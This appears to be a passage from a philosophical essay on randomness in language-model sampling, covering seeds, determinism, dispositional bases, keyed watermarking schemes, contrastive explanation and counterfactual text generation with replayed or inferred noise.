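Some seeds are fixed in advance. In the programming language C, the standard generator behaves as if its seed were 1 unless the programmer sets another, and programmers often pick a number such as 42 so that they can repeat their results. Other programs take the seed from the computer's clock. If the clock counts in milliseconds, anyone who knows the second in which the program started has only a thousand seeds to try.

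Programs can request seeds that are harder to guess from modern operating systems. The system draws these seeds from an entropy pool, a store of data into which it mixes the exact timing of events such as keystrokes and network traffic. Many processors also have a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits, which the operating system can add to the pool.

None of these sources requires fundamental chance. If physics is deterministic, earlier events determined when each key was pressed. Yet very different sources of seeds lead to nearly the same token frequencies. Bradley describes an idea that helps explain this, the method of arbitrary functions, which goes back to Henri Poincaré. If tiny differences at the start lead to different outcomes, and the starting points for each outcome are thoroughly mixed, then almost any smooth distribution of starting points gives nearly the same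 proportions of outcomes. Generators are designed to mix their seeds in this way. With a good generator seeded by a millisecond clock, "mat" should come out in about 66.5 percent of runs whether people use the model mainly in the morning or in the evening.

Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, uses this idea to develop a concept of chance compatible with deterministic laws. This concept makes the figure of 0.665 much more than a guess about somebody's keystrokes. But Bradley notes that each actual run still has one starting point, which leads to one outcome. The method also doesn't apply to a fixed seed, because a single value isn't a smooth spread.

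Some devices get their random numbers from quantum events, for example by sending a photon at a half-silvered mirror and recording whether it passes through. On the orthodox interpretation, nothing determines the seed before the photon reaches the mirror, so until then "mat" has a real chance between 0 and 1. Once the machine has stored the seed, the chance is 0 or 1. If the device supplies one seed for the whole answer, every token is determined before the first is generated, but if it supplies a new number for every token, each token is undetermined until its own number arrives.

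Some other interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, including Bohmian mechanics and the Everett interpretation, on which all the outcomes of a quantum event occur, each in a different branch of the universe. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) points out that objective probabilities then seem to be 0 or 1 again. *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (2021) adds the possibility that laws constrain the whole of history at once. The past alone then wouldn't determine the future, but there would still be no objective chance. A company that uses a quantum device to sample its chatbot's answers therefore can't be sure that they involve objective chance.

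### More answers than seeds

Even if the seed is a matter of chance, the chance of an output can differ from its computed probability. If a quantum device picked one of the toy generator's sixteen seeds, each with equal chance, "mat" would have a chance of 0.688 rather than the computed 0.665. With a 32-bit seed, the difference is tiny for a single token but very large for long texts.

Suppose an answer contains 33 points at which the model chooses between two equally probable tokens, and the software starts the generator from a new 32-bit seed for each answer. These choices allow $2^{33}$ different answers, each with a computed probability of about one in 8.6 billion. But there are only $2^{32}$ seeds, and each seed gives one answer, so at least half of the answers can never occur.

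The real proportion would be higher, since some seeds lead to the same answer. If the generator spreads its seeds over the answers as a random draw would, about 61 percent of the answers have no seed. An answer with exactly one seed has a share of one in 4.3 billion, twice its computed probability. In this example, no answer's share of the seeds equals its computed probability.

With a longer seed, the same problem arises in longer answers. A 256-bit seed has enough possible values to cover 256 two-way choices. But if each token in a 500-token answer carried as much information as in the cat example, the answer would contain about 600 bits, and nearly all such answers would have no seed that produces them. Users wouldn't notice, because even with a 32-bit seed they would need billions of runs to detect that answers were missing.

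These missing answers are a problem for anyone who identifies computed probabilities with chances. The network assigns each of them a probability above 0, and given only the weights and the prompt, the model can produce them. But the sampling set-up also includes its source of noise, and given the generator's rule and the length of its seed, the set-up can't produce them. By Eagle's principle, it therefore has no chance of producing them.

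### An argument that avoids the dispute

We may be able to show that the model's disposition has a basis without deciding whether chance is involved. Suppose first that it isn't. Then, rounding aside, the prompt and the number that the sampler receives determine the token. If we treat both as the stimulus, the disposition is surefire. For example, the set-up always outputs "mat" when it receives the cat prompt and the number 0.375. Together with that stimulus, the weights, settings and sampler are sufficient for the token, so they satisfy the first clause of the 1982 definition.

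Suppose that there is chance, because the number comes from a quantum device and the orthodox interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. The prompt alone is then the stimulus, and the set-up, including the device, fixes the chance of "mat", which satisfies the second clause. The disposition therefore seems to have a causal basis whether or not there is chance.

The first half of the argument may be about the wrong disposition. We wanted the basis of a disposition to output "mat" about two times in three after a certain prompt. A disposition to output "mat" after that prompt and the number 0.375 is a different one, because it has a different stimulus and a different manifestation.

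The model also seems to keep its disposition towards "sofa" during a run in which the number rules out "sofa". Barbara Vetter, quoted in *Extended Dispositionalism and Determinism* (Werner 2022), says that things in a deterministic universe still have potentialities to behave differently, but "no opportunities to exercise those potentialities". Werner objects that this isn't enough for philosophers who base all possibility on dispositions, because if the laws and the beginning of the universe couldn't have been different, the opportunities could never have arisen. A language model does get opportunities to output "sofa", in the runs where the number falls between 0.665 and 0.910.

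The two dispositions are closely related, though. Under inverse-transform sampling, only numbers below 0.665 give "mat", so if the numbers are evenly spread over many runs, "mat" comes up about two times in three. This doesn't follow without the even spread, since the same model with a fixed seed of 7 begins every answer with "mat". In a world without chance, then, the argument gives a basis to each of the finer dispositions. It gives one to the original disposition only if we include evenly spread noise in the stimulus or the set-up, and the manifestation is then a proportion of many runs rather than a single token.

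The argument still works if nothing causes the noise. Suppose a number simply appears in the device. The surefire disposition is unaffected, because a stimulus doesn't need a cause. If a hammer came into existence out of nothing and hit a glass, the glass would still break because of its microstructure. Similarly, once the number exists, the set-up turns it into a token just as it would any other number. The finer disposition therefore has a basis whether or not there is chance in the world.

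The disposition to output "mat" two times in three is less secure. If the uncaused number has a definite chance of falling below 0.665, as it would on the orthodox interpretation, the device and the weights together still fix the chance of "mat". But it may be that no probability applies to a spontaneous event, and the argument does not cover that case. "Mat" would then have no chance for a basis to fix, and the second clause would not apply. Engineers would probably reject such a device, because they test sources of noise for stable frequencies before relying on them.

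## Does the sampling seed belong to the basis?

The argument that a model's disposition has a basis with or without chance depended on the random numbers belonging to either the stimulus or the set-up. The seed determines those numbers, so what the basis is depends partly on where the seed belongs. The seed could be part of the basis, like the microstructure of a glass, part of the stimulus, like the force of the blow that breaks it, or a background condition, like the power supply. It could also have no place in the model's disposition.

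A shuffled deck of cards raises the same problem. Four of its 52 cards are aces, so the top card has a one in thirteen probability of being an ace, but the order of the cards determines which card is on top. A language model's weights are like the contents of the deck, and the seed is like the order.

### Four tests

A basis has to be in place when the stimulus arrives, so it matters whether the seed persists from one request to the next. Some philosophers also require a basis to be intrinsic, meaning that the thing would have it regardless of its surroundings. The basis of a probabilistic disposition has to fix a probability, so it also matters whether a different seed would change how often an output appears or only which output appears this time. A disposition is always towards something, so another test is whether the seed favours any kind of content. This test is the weakest, since a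 temperature setting fixes probabilities without favouring any topic.

The table applies the tests to a company's chatbot service.

| | In place before the request? | Inside the service? | What would another value change? | Favours some content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | How often each output appears | Yes |
| New seed for each request | At most for one request | Yes | Which output appears this time | No |
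| Seed sent with the request | No | No | Which output appears this time | No |
| Seed built into the product | Yes | Yes | Which output appears every time | Hardly |

Suppose a service answers the cat prompt a million times at temperature 1, using a new seed for each request, and "mat" comes first in about 66.5 percent of the answers. If engineers replaced all million seeds with others drawn in the same way, many answers would change, but the percentage would stay almost the same. So no individual seed is part of what makes "mat" come first about two-thirds of the time.

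The test of persistence is harder to apply when the random number generator keeps its state in memory between requests. In a sense, the service is disposed to give one particular answer to the next request, just as a deck with an ace on top is disposed to yield an ace. But that disposition lasts for only one request, whereas the disposition to output "mat" two times in three may last for months.

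A lasting disposition could still have a succession of bases. David Lewis's 1997 paper *Finkish Dispositions* describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one property that makes it fragile but immediately gain another, which would make it break. Successive seeds can't be momentary bases of the model's disposition in the same way, because each of the glass's properties is enough, together with the blow, to break it, whereas no single seed is enough, together with the prompt and the weights, to give "mat" a probability of 0.665. In the toy generator, for example, seed 7 makes "mat" certain and seed 2 rules it out.

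The sampler needs a seed, but any seed will do, so having one is a background condition. McKitrick counts such conditions among the circumstances in which a disposition manifests. For example, a struck glass breaks only if the temperature is suitable and gravity is ordinary. The particular value of the seed is not a background condition, because it can change which token comes out.

By these tests, the method of choosing seeds belongs to the basis of the service's disposition, unlike the seeds it picks. The method stays in place between requests, and changing it can change the frequencies. For example, if a faulty service picked only seeds whose first number was below 0.5, "mat" would come first in every answer to the cat prompt, and its frequency would rise from two thirds to 1. Similarly, a casino's shuffling machine helps give the top card its one in thirteen probability of being an ace,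 although no particular order of the cards does.

### Must the basis be inside the thing?

Lewis's account of dispositions requires the basis to be intrinsic. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* sets out his full analysis, in which the stimulus and the basis would together have to be an "$x$-complete cause" of the response, where $x$ is the thing that has the disposition. Such a cause includes everything relevant that is intrinsic to $x$, but may leave out events elsewhere.

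On this analysis, whether the cause must include the seed depends on what $x$ is. If $x$ is a file of weights, the seed is outside it, so an $x$-complete cause of "mat" can leave the seed out. If $x$ is a server with a generator running inside it, the generator's state is one of the server's own properties and helps to produce the token, so the cause has to include it.

Lewis also held that exact intrinsic duplicates have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. In his example, a sorcerer resolves to cast a protective spell on a fragile glass the instant anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it's an intrinsic duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is as fragile as they are and that the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer rather than the glass.

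Two people who download the same open model similarly have duplicate files. If one of them runs it on a machine that always starts from seed 7, that machine never begins an answer to the cat prompt with "sofa". The fixed seed prevents this without changing the file, so by Lewis's principle both files are still equally disposed to produce "sofa" when a sampler gives them varied noise.

Prior and colleagues, by contrast, don't require a basis to be intrinsic, so their definition allows a seed on another machine to be part of it. But McKitrick's objection, that a sufficient cause could lie entirely outside the object, applies here too. For example, a company could put a program in front of its network that outputs "mat" if the seed is even and "sofa" if it is odd, without using the network. Each output would have a sufficient cause, but no part of that cause would be a property of the network.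 The network has no disposition to give these answers, so the seed can't be the basis of one.

Hoffman, who holds that every disposition needs an intrinsic basis, reports J. L. Mackie's objection that two objects could have all the same intrinsic properties and still have different dispositions. McKitrick gives several examples of dispositions that can differ between such objects.

### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

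Besides vulnerability, McKitrick gives an example of an extrinsic disposition that she takes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. His front-door key has the power to open locks of a certain design, and it can lose that power only if it changes, for example by bending. It also has the power to open his front door, but it loses that power without changing if someone fits a different lock.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible reply, that the key has only the power to open locks of a certain design, and that "the power to open Shoemaker's front door" is either another name for that power or doesn't name a genuine property. McKitrick answers that the power to open the door is the one most people care about. If someone changed the lock and the key together so that they still fitted, the owner would hardly mind that the key no longer opened locks of the old design.

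Her comparison of weight with mass is closer to the case of the seed. She borrows Stephen Yablo's definitions, on which mass is a disposition to produce a certain scale reading in a gravitational field of a stated strength, while weight is a disposition to produce a certain scale reading in the local field, whatever its strength. An astronaut who flies to the moon keeps the same mass but loses weight. A network's disposition to output "mat" with a probability of 0.665, given temperature 1 and evenly spread noise, is like mass, because every copy of the file has it. How the network would answer on its current server is more like weight. It would begin with "mat" on a server that always starts from seed 7, but moving it to one that always starts from seed 2 would change the first word to "sofa".

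McKitrick also considers the objection that some apparent extrinsic dispositions are combinations of an intrinsic disposition and a fact about the surroundings. For example, there is a sense in which an object is visible only when the lights are on. Calling it visible in that sense may just mean that it could be seen in good light and that the light is good. She replies that the combination still behaves like a disposition, because it has a typical manifestation and typical circumstances, and we can predict from it that someone who looked at the object would see it. By the same reasoning, "would begin with 'mat' here" could express an extrinsic disposition of the network.

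Even Lewis found it hard to treat dispositions consistently as intrinsic. He suggested saying that a glass protected by packing material is disposed to break when struck without the packing, which leaves room to deny that it is disposed to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this denial conflicts with his principle about duplicates, since an unpacked duplicate of the glass surely is disposed to break when struck.

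The dispute over the seed is mostly about how to describe agreed facts. We can say that the network has an extrinsic disposition to begin with "mat" on a particular server, or that the server, with the network and the seed inside it, has an intrinsic one. Both descriptions include the seed among the causes of "mat". The second is more practical because it separates what a person gets by copying the network's file from what belongs to the machine. A researcher who measures a model's probabilities on one computer can then expect the same probabilities on another, whatever seeds the two use.

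### The file, the service and the run

A weight file contains no seed. Its dispositions are the ones it keeps wherever someone runs it, so the seed is not part of their basis. This is close to Mellor's view that the object has the propensity, while a company's whole service is closer to what Popper thought has it. Whether a seed is part of the basis for the service's dispositions depends on how the company uses it.

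It's odd to say that a single run has dispositions, because a run is an event, but the machine can have them. Once it has computed the logits, it briefly has a surefire disposition to output a particular token, such as "mat". The basis of that disposition includes the random number generator's state as well as the logits. The disposition disappears as soon as the machine outputs the token.

Lewis notes that when two things produce a response together, we can often attribute the disposition to either of them or to the pair. For example, a yellow disc is disposed to cause a sensation of yellow in him, he is disposed to have that sensation when he meets the disc, and the two together are disposed to produce it when they meet. We could describe a network and a source of noise in the same three ways, since they produce tokens together. But they don't contribute equally, because replacing the source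 of noise with another good one leaves the frequencies of the tokens the same, whereas replacing the network will almost certainly change them.

### Sent with the request or built into the product

Some services let users send a seed along with their text. The seed then looks like part of the stimulus, because it comes from outside the service and may differ from one user to the next. If the stimulus includes the seed, the service has a surefire disposition, apart from rounding errors, and the basis of that disposition doesn't include the seed. How often the service answers "mat" then depends partly on which seeds users send, just as how often glasses break depends partly on how hard people hit them.

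A company could instead build one seed permanently into a product, so that the generator resets to seed 7 at the start of every request. With inverse-transform sampling at temperature 1, the product's answer to the cat prompt would then always begin with "mat".

This product has a standing surefire disposition to output "mat", not a disposition to output it two times in three. The seed is part of the basis because it stays in place between requests, it's inside the product, and a different seed could have made the answer "sofa" every time. The weights are part of the basis too, since a basis can be a combination of properties. Greedy decoding also always produces "mat" here, but it doesn't use a seed. So two products can have the same surefire disposition with different bases, just as crystal glasses and eggshells are both fragile because of different properties.

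A built-in seed could affect the style of the answers. Software often sorts the tokens from most to least probable before it samples. If it places them along the line in that order, seed 7's first number, 0.375, always selects the most probable token when that token's probability is above 0.375. Seed 2's first number, 0.8125, would often select a less probable first token, so a product with seed 2 might begin its answers less conventionally than one with seed 7. This effect depends as much on the sorting as on the seed. If the software listed the tokens alphabetically, neither seed would favour probable tokens.

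A different sampler can also get a different token from the same seed. The toy generator's seed 2 gives 0.8125, 0.25 and 0.4375. Inverse-transform sampling uses only the first number and selects "sofa". Gumbel-max uses all three, one for each token, and converts them to Gumbel values of 1.57, −0.33 and 0.19. Adding these to the logits at temperature 1 gives totals of 3.57 for "mat", 0.67 for "sofa" and 0.19 for "roof", so Gumbel-max selects "mat".

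| Seed | Inverse-transform sampling | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | mat | mat |
| 2 | sofa | mat |

Seed 2 leads to "sofa" only with a certain network, prompt, temperature, sampler and order of tokens. With another prompt it might lead to "Paris", so it would be a mistake to call it the seed for "sofa". The weights also need software to run them, but with the same prompt and settings they give "mat" the same probability under either sampler. A seed by itself isn't directed at any output, so it can't alone be the basis of a disposition to produce one.

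### Noise made from a secret key

Keyed watermarking is a harder case. A watermark here is a statistical pattern in a text that shows which service produced it. One way to create the pattern is to control the sampling noise without changing the network's probabilities.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a scheme of this kind in 2022, while he was working at OpenAI. The company keeps a secret key, which is a long random number. At each step, the software puts the key and the last few tokens of the text into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

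$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's computed probability. If the function returns 0.5 for "mat", 0.9 for "sofa" and 0.3 for "roof", the values at temperature 1 are 0.353, 0.650 and nearly 0, so the software picks "sofa". Gumbel-max sampling picks the same token from the same three numbers, because the two rules are mathematically equivalent. Only the origin of the noise is new.

To check a text, the company recomputes the $r_i$ of each token in it, which takes only the key and the text. In a text that somebody else wrote, these numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. In a watermarked text they tend to be higher, because the software favoured tokens with high numbers. When token $i$ wins, its number averages $1/(1+p_i)$, so over many steps like the cat example the average is

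$$\sum_i p_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+p_i} = \frac{0.665}{1.665}+\frac{0.245}{1.245}+\frac{0.090}{1.090} \approx 0.68$$

Over 100 such tokens, an average of 0.68 is about six standard deviations above the average expected for unmarked text. But this kind of watermark needs a network that leaves some choice, because when only one token is possible at a step, that token's number averages 0.5 and the step adds nothing to the pattern.

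The numbers look random to someone without the key, and over many different contexts each token comes up with its computed probability. But the key and the last few tokens completely determine the numbers. Whenever a user enters "The cat sat on the", the software computes the same three numbers and gives the same next token. For this prompt, the service behaves exactly like a product with a built-in seed, and a user who repeats the prompt will notice that the token stays the same.

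Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir solve this problem in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Their software begins each answer with ordinary random sampling. Once the tokens so far are unpredictable enough, it puts them into the function together with the key and uses the result for the rest of the answer. Two answers to the same prompt almost always begin differently, so they get different noise. Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the ordinary one, however many times it queries them.

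In Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024 and has used in its Gemini chatbot, the key only partly determines each token. The software draws several candidate tokens from the network's distribution and compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. In each round, it uses the key and the recent tokens to score every token in the vocabulary. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, and a random choice breaks ties.

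In a single round with two candidates and scores of 0 or 1, the key might give "mat" a 1 and the other tokens a 0. Then "mat" wins whenever at least one candidate is "mat", and its probability rises from 0.665 to 0.888. If the scores are reversed, "mat" wins only when both candidates are "mat", and its probability falls to 0.443. The two probabilities average 0.665. So the key changes the probabilities in each context, but the changes cancel out over many contexts.

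### Codewords in place of seeds

A later paper, *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), gives every answer a new seed with a hidden structure. It treats the model as a procedure that takes a prompt and a seed, which is a random string of 0s and 1s, and returns a text that depends on both. To watermark an answer, the software replaces the random string with a codeword that looks random but can be recognised by the holder of the key.

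The text can carry traces of the codeword without changing the overall probabilities. Suppose a secret rule assigns 1 to "mat" and 0 to "sofa" and "roof". If the next digit of the codeword is 1, the software outputs "mat". If the digit is 0, it outputs "mat" with probability 0.33, and otherwise chooses between "sofa" and "roof" in their usual proportions. Since half of the codeword's digits are 1s, the overall probability of "mat" is still about 0.665. But the digit assigned to the output word now matches the codeword's digit about 83 percent of the time instead of half the time. The detector can still find the codeword because error-correcting codes are designed to be readable despite errors.

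*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) also uses secret functions that assign each token a 0 or a 1. It shows that if the codeword were truly random, the software would draw each token with exactly the model's own probability. The codeword is only pseudorandom, so the proof needs one more step. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) gives that step for a related scheme based on inverse-transform sampling. If an efficient program could tell watermarked texts from ordinary ones, a programmer could use it to build another efficient program that tells pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones. No efficient program can do that if the generator is good, so no efficient program can tell the texts apart.

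*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) sets out the requirements for such a watermark. Text unrelated to the key should almost never count as watermarked, and nobody without the key should be able to tell marked text from unmarked text. The mark should also survive a small number of edits, even by someone who knows the key.

### Where the key belongs

The key stays the same between requests and is stored in the service, but not in the weight file. It raises the probability that the company's detector will recognise a long answer from almost 0 to almost 1, provided that the network gave more than one token a substantial probability at enough steps, but it doesn't change how often any token comes up when averaged over many different contexts. The key is therefore part of a basis for the disposition to produce recognisable texts, but not for the disposition to output "mat"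 two times in three.

An ordinary seed doesn't do this, because its effects on different answers share no lasting pattern. A watermarking key leaves a shared pattern in thousands of answers to unrelated questions. In Aaronson's scheme and in SynthID-Text, a fixed key may favour "mat" after one phrase and "sofa" after another. A different key would favour other combinations, but neither key would make the service write more about any particular subject.

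The marked texts score higher than unmarked ones whether or not anyone works out the scores, so the pattern exists even for people who can't find it because they lack the key. Newer schemes also use separate keys to make the mark and to find it. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), the software uses a secret key to sign part of the answer and hides the signature in later tokens, and anyone with the public key can check it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) likewise separates a secret key from a verification key, and considers versions in which the verification key is public. In these schemes, the secret key helps to cause the pattern. Publishing a verification key lets more people see the pattern but has no effect on texts that already exist.

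Changing the key and the weights one at a time shows what each does. If the company replaces the key and keeps the network, "mat" comes up as often as before over many contexts, but the old detector no longer works on new answers. The same would happen if someone stole the weights without the key and sampled with ordinary noise. If the company instead keeps the key and trains a new network, the probability of "mat" may be completely different, but in Aaronson's scheme the old detector still works.

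## What explains why this token came out rather than another?

A user who asks why a model answered "mat" after "The cat sat on the" might want to know why "mat" was likely. The weights, prompt and settings explain that, since they set its probability at 0.665. Or the user might want to know why "mat" came out this time rather than "sofa". It's doubtful that the weights, prompt and settings can explain this, since they were the same in the runs that produced "sofa".

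### Explaining something that might not have happened

Carl Hempel, who developed the standard theory of scientific explanation in the mid-twentieth century, held that a statistical explanation must show that the event was highly probable. On this view, "sofa", which had a probability of 0.245, would have no explanation. Peter Railton dropped this requirement in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978). His main example is a uranium nucleus that decays despite having only a tiny chance of doing so. A physicist can explain the decay by citing the law that gives every such nucleus a certain chance of decaying in a given time, deducing this nucleus's chance, and then adding that it did decay, which doesn't follow from the law or the chance.

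For a language model, the explanation would consist of the rule that turns logits into probabilities, the deduced probability of 0.665 for "mat", and the fact that "mat" came out. The explanation of "sofa" would differ only in the probability and the token that came out. Treating likely and unlikely tokens alike seems right, but neither explanation would show why the answer was "mat" and not "sofa".

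Railton also held that probabilities explain outcomes only when the process really is chancy. If a process is deterministic, he thought, they merely describe it and play no part in bringing the outcome about. The stored number 0.665 that an inverse-transform sampler uses still helps explain the token, but it does so as an ordinary cause rather than as a chance.

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that we explain an event by giving information about its causes. Chancy events have causes, so we can explain them. But to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need a cause of what happened that wouldn't have been a cause of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because a university in Melbourne invited him. The invitation presumably wouldn't have been a cause of a trip to Uppsala. If an atom decays by chance,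 however, everything that led to the decay could equally have led to the atom surviving. Lewis concluded that we can explain why a chancy event happened, but not why it happened rather than its alternative.

By this test, the sampler's receiving the number 0.375 explains why the model produced "mat" rather than "sofa". If the model had produced "sofa", the number would have been between 0.665 and 0.910, so 0.375 is part of the history of "mat" but would not have been part of the history of "sofa". This explanation holds even if the number came from a quantum device, although on the orthodox interpretation of quantum theory, nothing explains why the device produced 0.375 rather than 0.8.

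The answer also depends on which alternative the token is compared with. In a model with a full vocabulary, almost no random number would have produced "Paris" after the cat prompt, so the weights and the prompt explain why the output was "mat" rather than "Paris". Under top-k sampling with k = 2, the truncation explains why it wasn't "roof". The random number matters for alternatives that had a substantial probability.

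Christopher Hitchcock, in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999), argues against Lewis's compromise. He thinks that if we can explain chancy events at all, we can also explain why they happened rather than their alternatives. Roughly, a factor helps explain why one outcome occurred rather than another if it affects the probability of the first, given that one of the two occurred. After the cat prompt, the probability of "mat", given that either "mat" or "sofa" came out, is $0.665/(0.665+0.245)$, or 0.73. Suppose that after "The dog slept on the", "mat" has a probability of 0.2 and "sofa" 0.6. The same calculation then gives 0.25. So the choice of prompt helps explain why the answer was "mat" rather than "sofa", and this explanation doesn't require determinism.

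The softmax makes Hitchcock's test easy to apply, because

$$\frac{p_{\text{mat}}}{p_{\text{mat}}+p_{\text{sofa}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{mat}}-z_{\text{sofa}})/T}}$$

The formula contains only the temperature and the gap between the two logits. If a neuron raises only the logit of "roof", it lowers the probabilities of both "mat" and "sofa" but does not help explain why one of them came out rather than the other.

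Lewis could correctly reply that the cat prompt was also there in the runs that produced "sofa". Hitchcock's factors can't distinguish between runs with the same prompt. They explain why "mat" comes out more often than "sofa", which may be all a developer wants to know, but a user puzzled by one particular answer is asking for the kind of explanation Lewis required.

### Raising a probability and causing a token

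Suppose a developer retrains a model, and the probability of "mat" rises from 0.5 to 0.665. If the new model then outputs "mat", the retraining may not have caused that output.

If the sampler puts "mat" at the start of the line, a random number of 0.375 gives "mat" with both the old and the new weights, while 0.6 gives "mat" only with the new ones. Of the runs in which the new model outputs "mat", the old model would also have output "mat" in $0.5/0.665$, or about 75 percent, so the retraining changed the output in the other 25 percent.

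So a rise in probability shows that the change makes a difference in some runs, but not which runs or exactly how many. Another sampler might use its random numbers differently with the new weights, so that many runs switch away from "mat" and even more switch to it. From the two probabilities alone, we can conclude only that the retraining made the difference in somewhere between 25 and 75 percent of the "mat" runs.

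A change can also cause a token to come out while making it less probable. Suppose "mat", "sofa" and "roof" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and retraining changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the random number is 0.85, the old model outputs "roof", which runs from 0.8 to 1. In the new model, "sofa" runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so the same number gives "sofa", even though retraining made "sofa" less probable.

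### Keeping the noise and changing the words

To find out which runs a change affects, we have to make the change and keep the sampling noise the same. This is the idea behind structural causal models, which calculate each variable from its causes and a noise term. Changing the prompt and drawing new noise shows what the language model tends to do with the new prompt, while reusing the old noise shows what would have happened in that particular run.

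Chatzi and colleagues rerun texts in this way, using a causal model that treats the sampler as a function of the probabilities and the noise. Their software records the random number generator's state at every step. It then changes a word of the finished text and generates the rest again, restoring the recorded state at each step. Reusing the seed wouldn't work, because the software restarts partway through the text, and the random numbers first used for the opening words would go to later ones.

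In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who searches for a wish-granting island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. The story diverged after a few words when they sampled with new noise. When they reused the original noise, the entire next sentence stayed the same, but Maeve later wished for her lost love to return, and he did. So in that run, the sad ending depended on the name.

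A larger test with two models and 2,000 questions replaced one randomly chosen token in each answer, twice per answer. For both models, the text after the replacement stayed closer to the original with the old noise than with new noise.

This method can detect effects that don't show up in averages. The researchers had Llama 3 invent census records, and the men and women in them had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the income with the same random noise as before. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. The test included only 114 people, so it illustrates the method better than it measures the model's bias.

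### Working out the noise afterwards

Usually nobody has recorded the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, published a method for inferring it from the text:

1. Draw noise at random from all the noise that would have made the original model produce the observed text.
2. Change the weights or the prompt.
3. Run the changed model with the inferred noise.

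Suppose the model in the cat example uses Gumbel-max sampling at temperature 1 and outputs "sofa". Then "sofa" must have had the largest total of logit and noise. This total follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is $\ln 11.107$, or 2.41. Say the algorithm draws 2.77 from this distribution. The logit of "sofa" is 1, so its noise was 1.77. The algorithm then draws totals for the other two tokens, allowing only values below 2.77. If it draws 1.86 for "mat" and 0.28 for "roof", subtracting their logits gives noise of −0.14 and 0.28.

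Now suppose an edit to the weights raises the logit of "mat" from 2 to 3. With the same noise, the total for "mat" is 2.86, which is higher than the 2.77 for "sofa", so the model would have produced "mat" instead. If the edit had raised the logit only to 2.5, the model would still have produced "sofa".

The method would give a definite answer if the noise had been recorded. Without a record it gives a probability, because other noise could also have produced "sofa". The edit lowers the probability of "sofa" from 0.245 to 0.114, and any noise that produces "sofa" after the edit also produced it before. So in 47 percent of the cases that originally produced "sofa", the edit would have left it unchanged, and in the other 53 percent "mat" would have replaced it.

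Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of edits. They edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, using MEMIT, a technique that rewrites a chosen fact in a model's weights. They then took 500 sentences that the original model had completed from Wikipedia openings and regenerated them with the edited model and the inferred noise. Few of these sentences would have concerned the Louvre, so an ideal edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. The regenerated sentences typically differed from the originals by 10 to 15 percent, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. That was the smallest difference among the techniques they tested. If they had used new noise, they couldn't have separated the effects of the edit from ordinary random variation.

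Another test used 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris before the edit. After the edit, 54.6 percent placed it in Rome and 45.4 percent still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

More recently, *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to writing by school and university students. A teacher may want to show a student a better version of their summary, but a chatbot tends to write something completely different. The researchers infer the noise that would have made a language model write the student's text. They then change the prompt to ask for a version that deserves a particular score, and generate it with the inferred noise.

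Replaying the noise raised the rewrites' similarity to the students' summaries from 0.314 to 0.560, on a scale where 1 means identical, and to a set of longer essays from 0.305 to 0.402. It didn't help the rewrites earn the requested scores, so the researchers had to train the model further, which lowered the similarity for summaries to 0.391. Four teachers compared 200 pairs of rewrites, one from this full system and one from a model told only to make minimal edits. They found the full system's version more similar to the student's in 64 pairs, less similar in 39, and tied in 97.

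These results show that inferred noise is useful for steering text, but students, not a sampler, wrote the summaries, so there was no real noise to recover. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge this and describe Gumbel-max as a modelling choice. Their full system also multiplies the noise by 0.1 or 0.05, which has the same effect as sampling at a very low temperature.

### Two samplers, two answers

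Even when a model did write the text, the answer can depend on how its sampler uses the noise. Suppose the tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a change to the prompt makes them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The sampler uses inverse-transform sampling and draws 0.65. Before the prompt changes, B covers 0.4 to 0.7, so the draw gives B. Afterward, B covers 0.1 to 0.6 and C covers 0.6 to 1, so the same draw gives C.

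This is strange, because B's probability rose by two thirds and C's by only one third. The draw gives C only because A, which comes first on the line, shrank and shifted the other stretches to the left. If the software had listed B first, every draw that gave B before the change would still have given B after it.

Gumbel-max always keeps B here. In logarithms, the change adds 0.51 to B's total but only 0.29 to C's, and subtracts 1.39 from A's, so if B had the largest total before the change, it still has the largest afterwards.

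The table shows what would happen in 100 typical runs if each were repeated with the same noise and the new prompt.

| Before and after the change | Inverse-transform | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | 10 |
| A, then B | 30 | 17.9 |
| A, then C | 0 | 12.1 |
| B, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B, then C | 10 | 0 |
| C, then B | 0 | 2.1 |
| C, then C | 30 | 27.9 |

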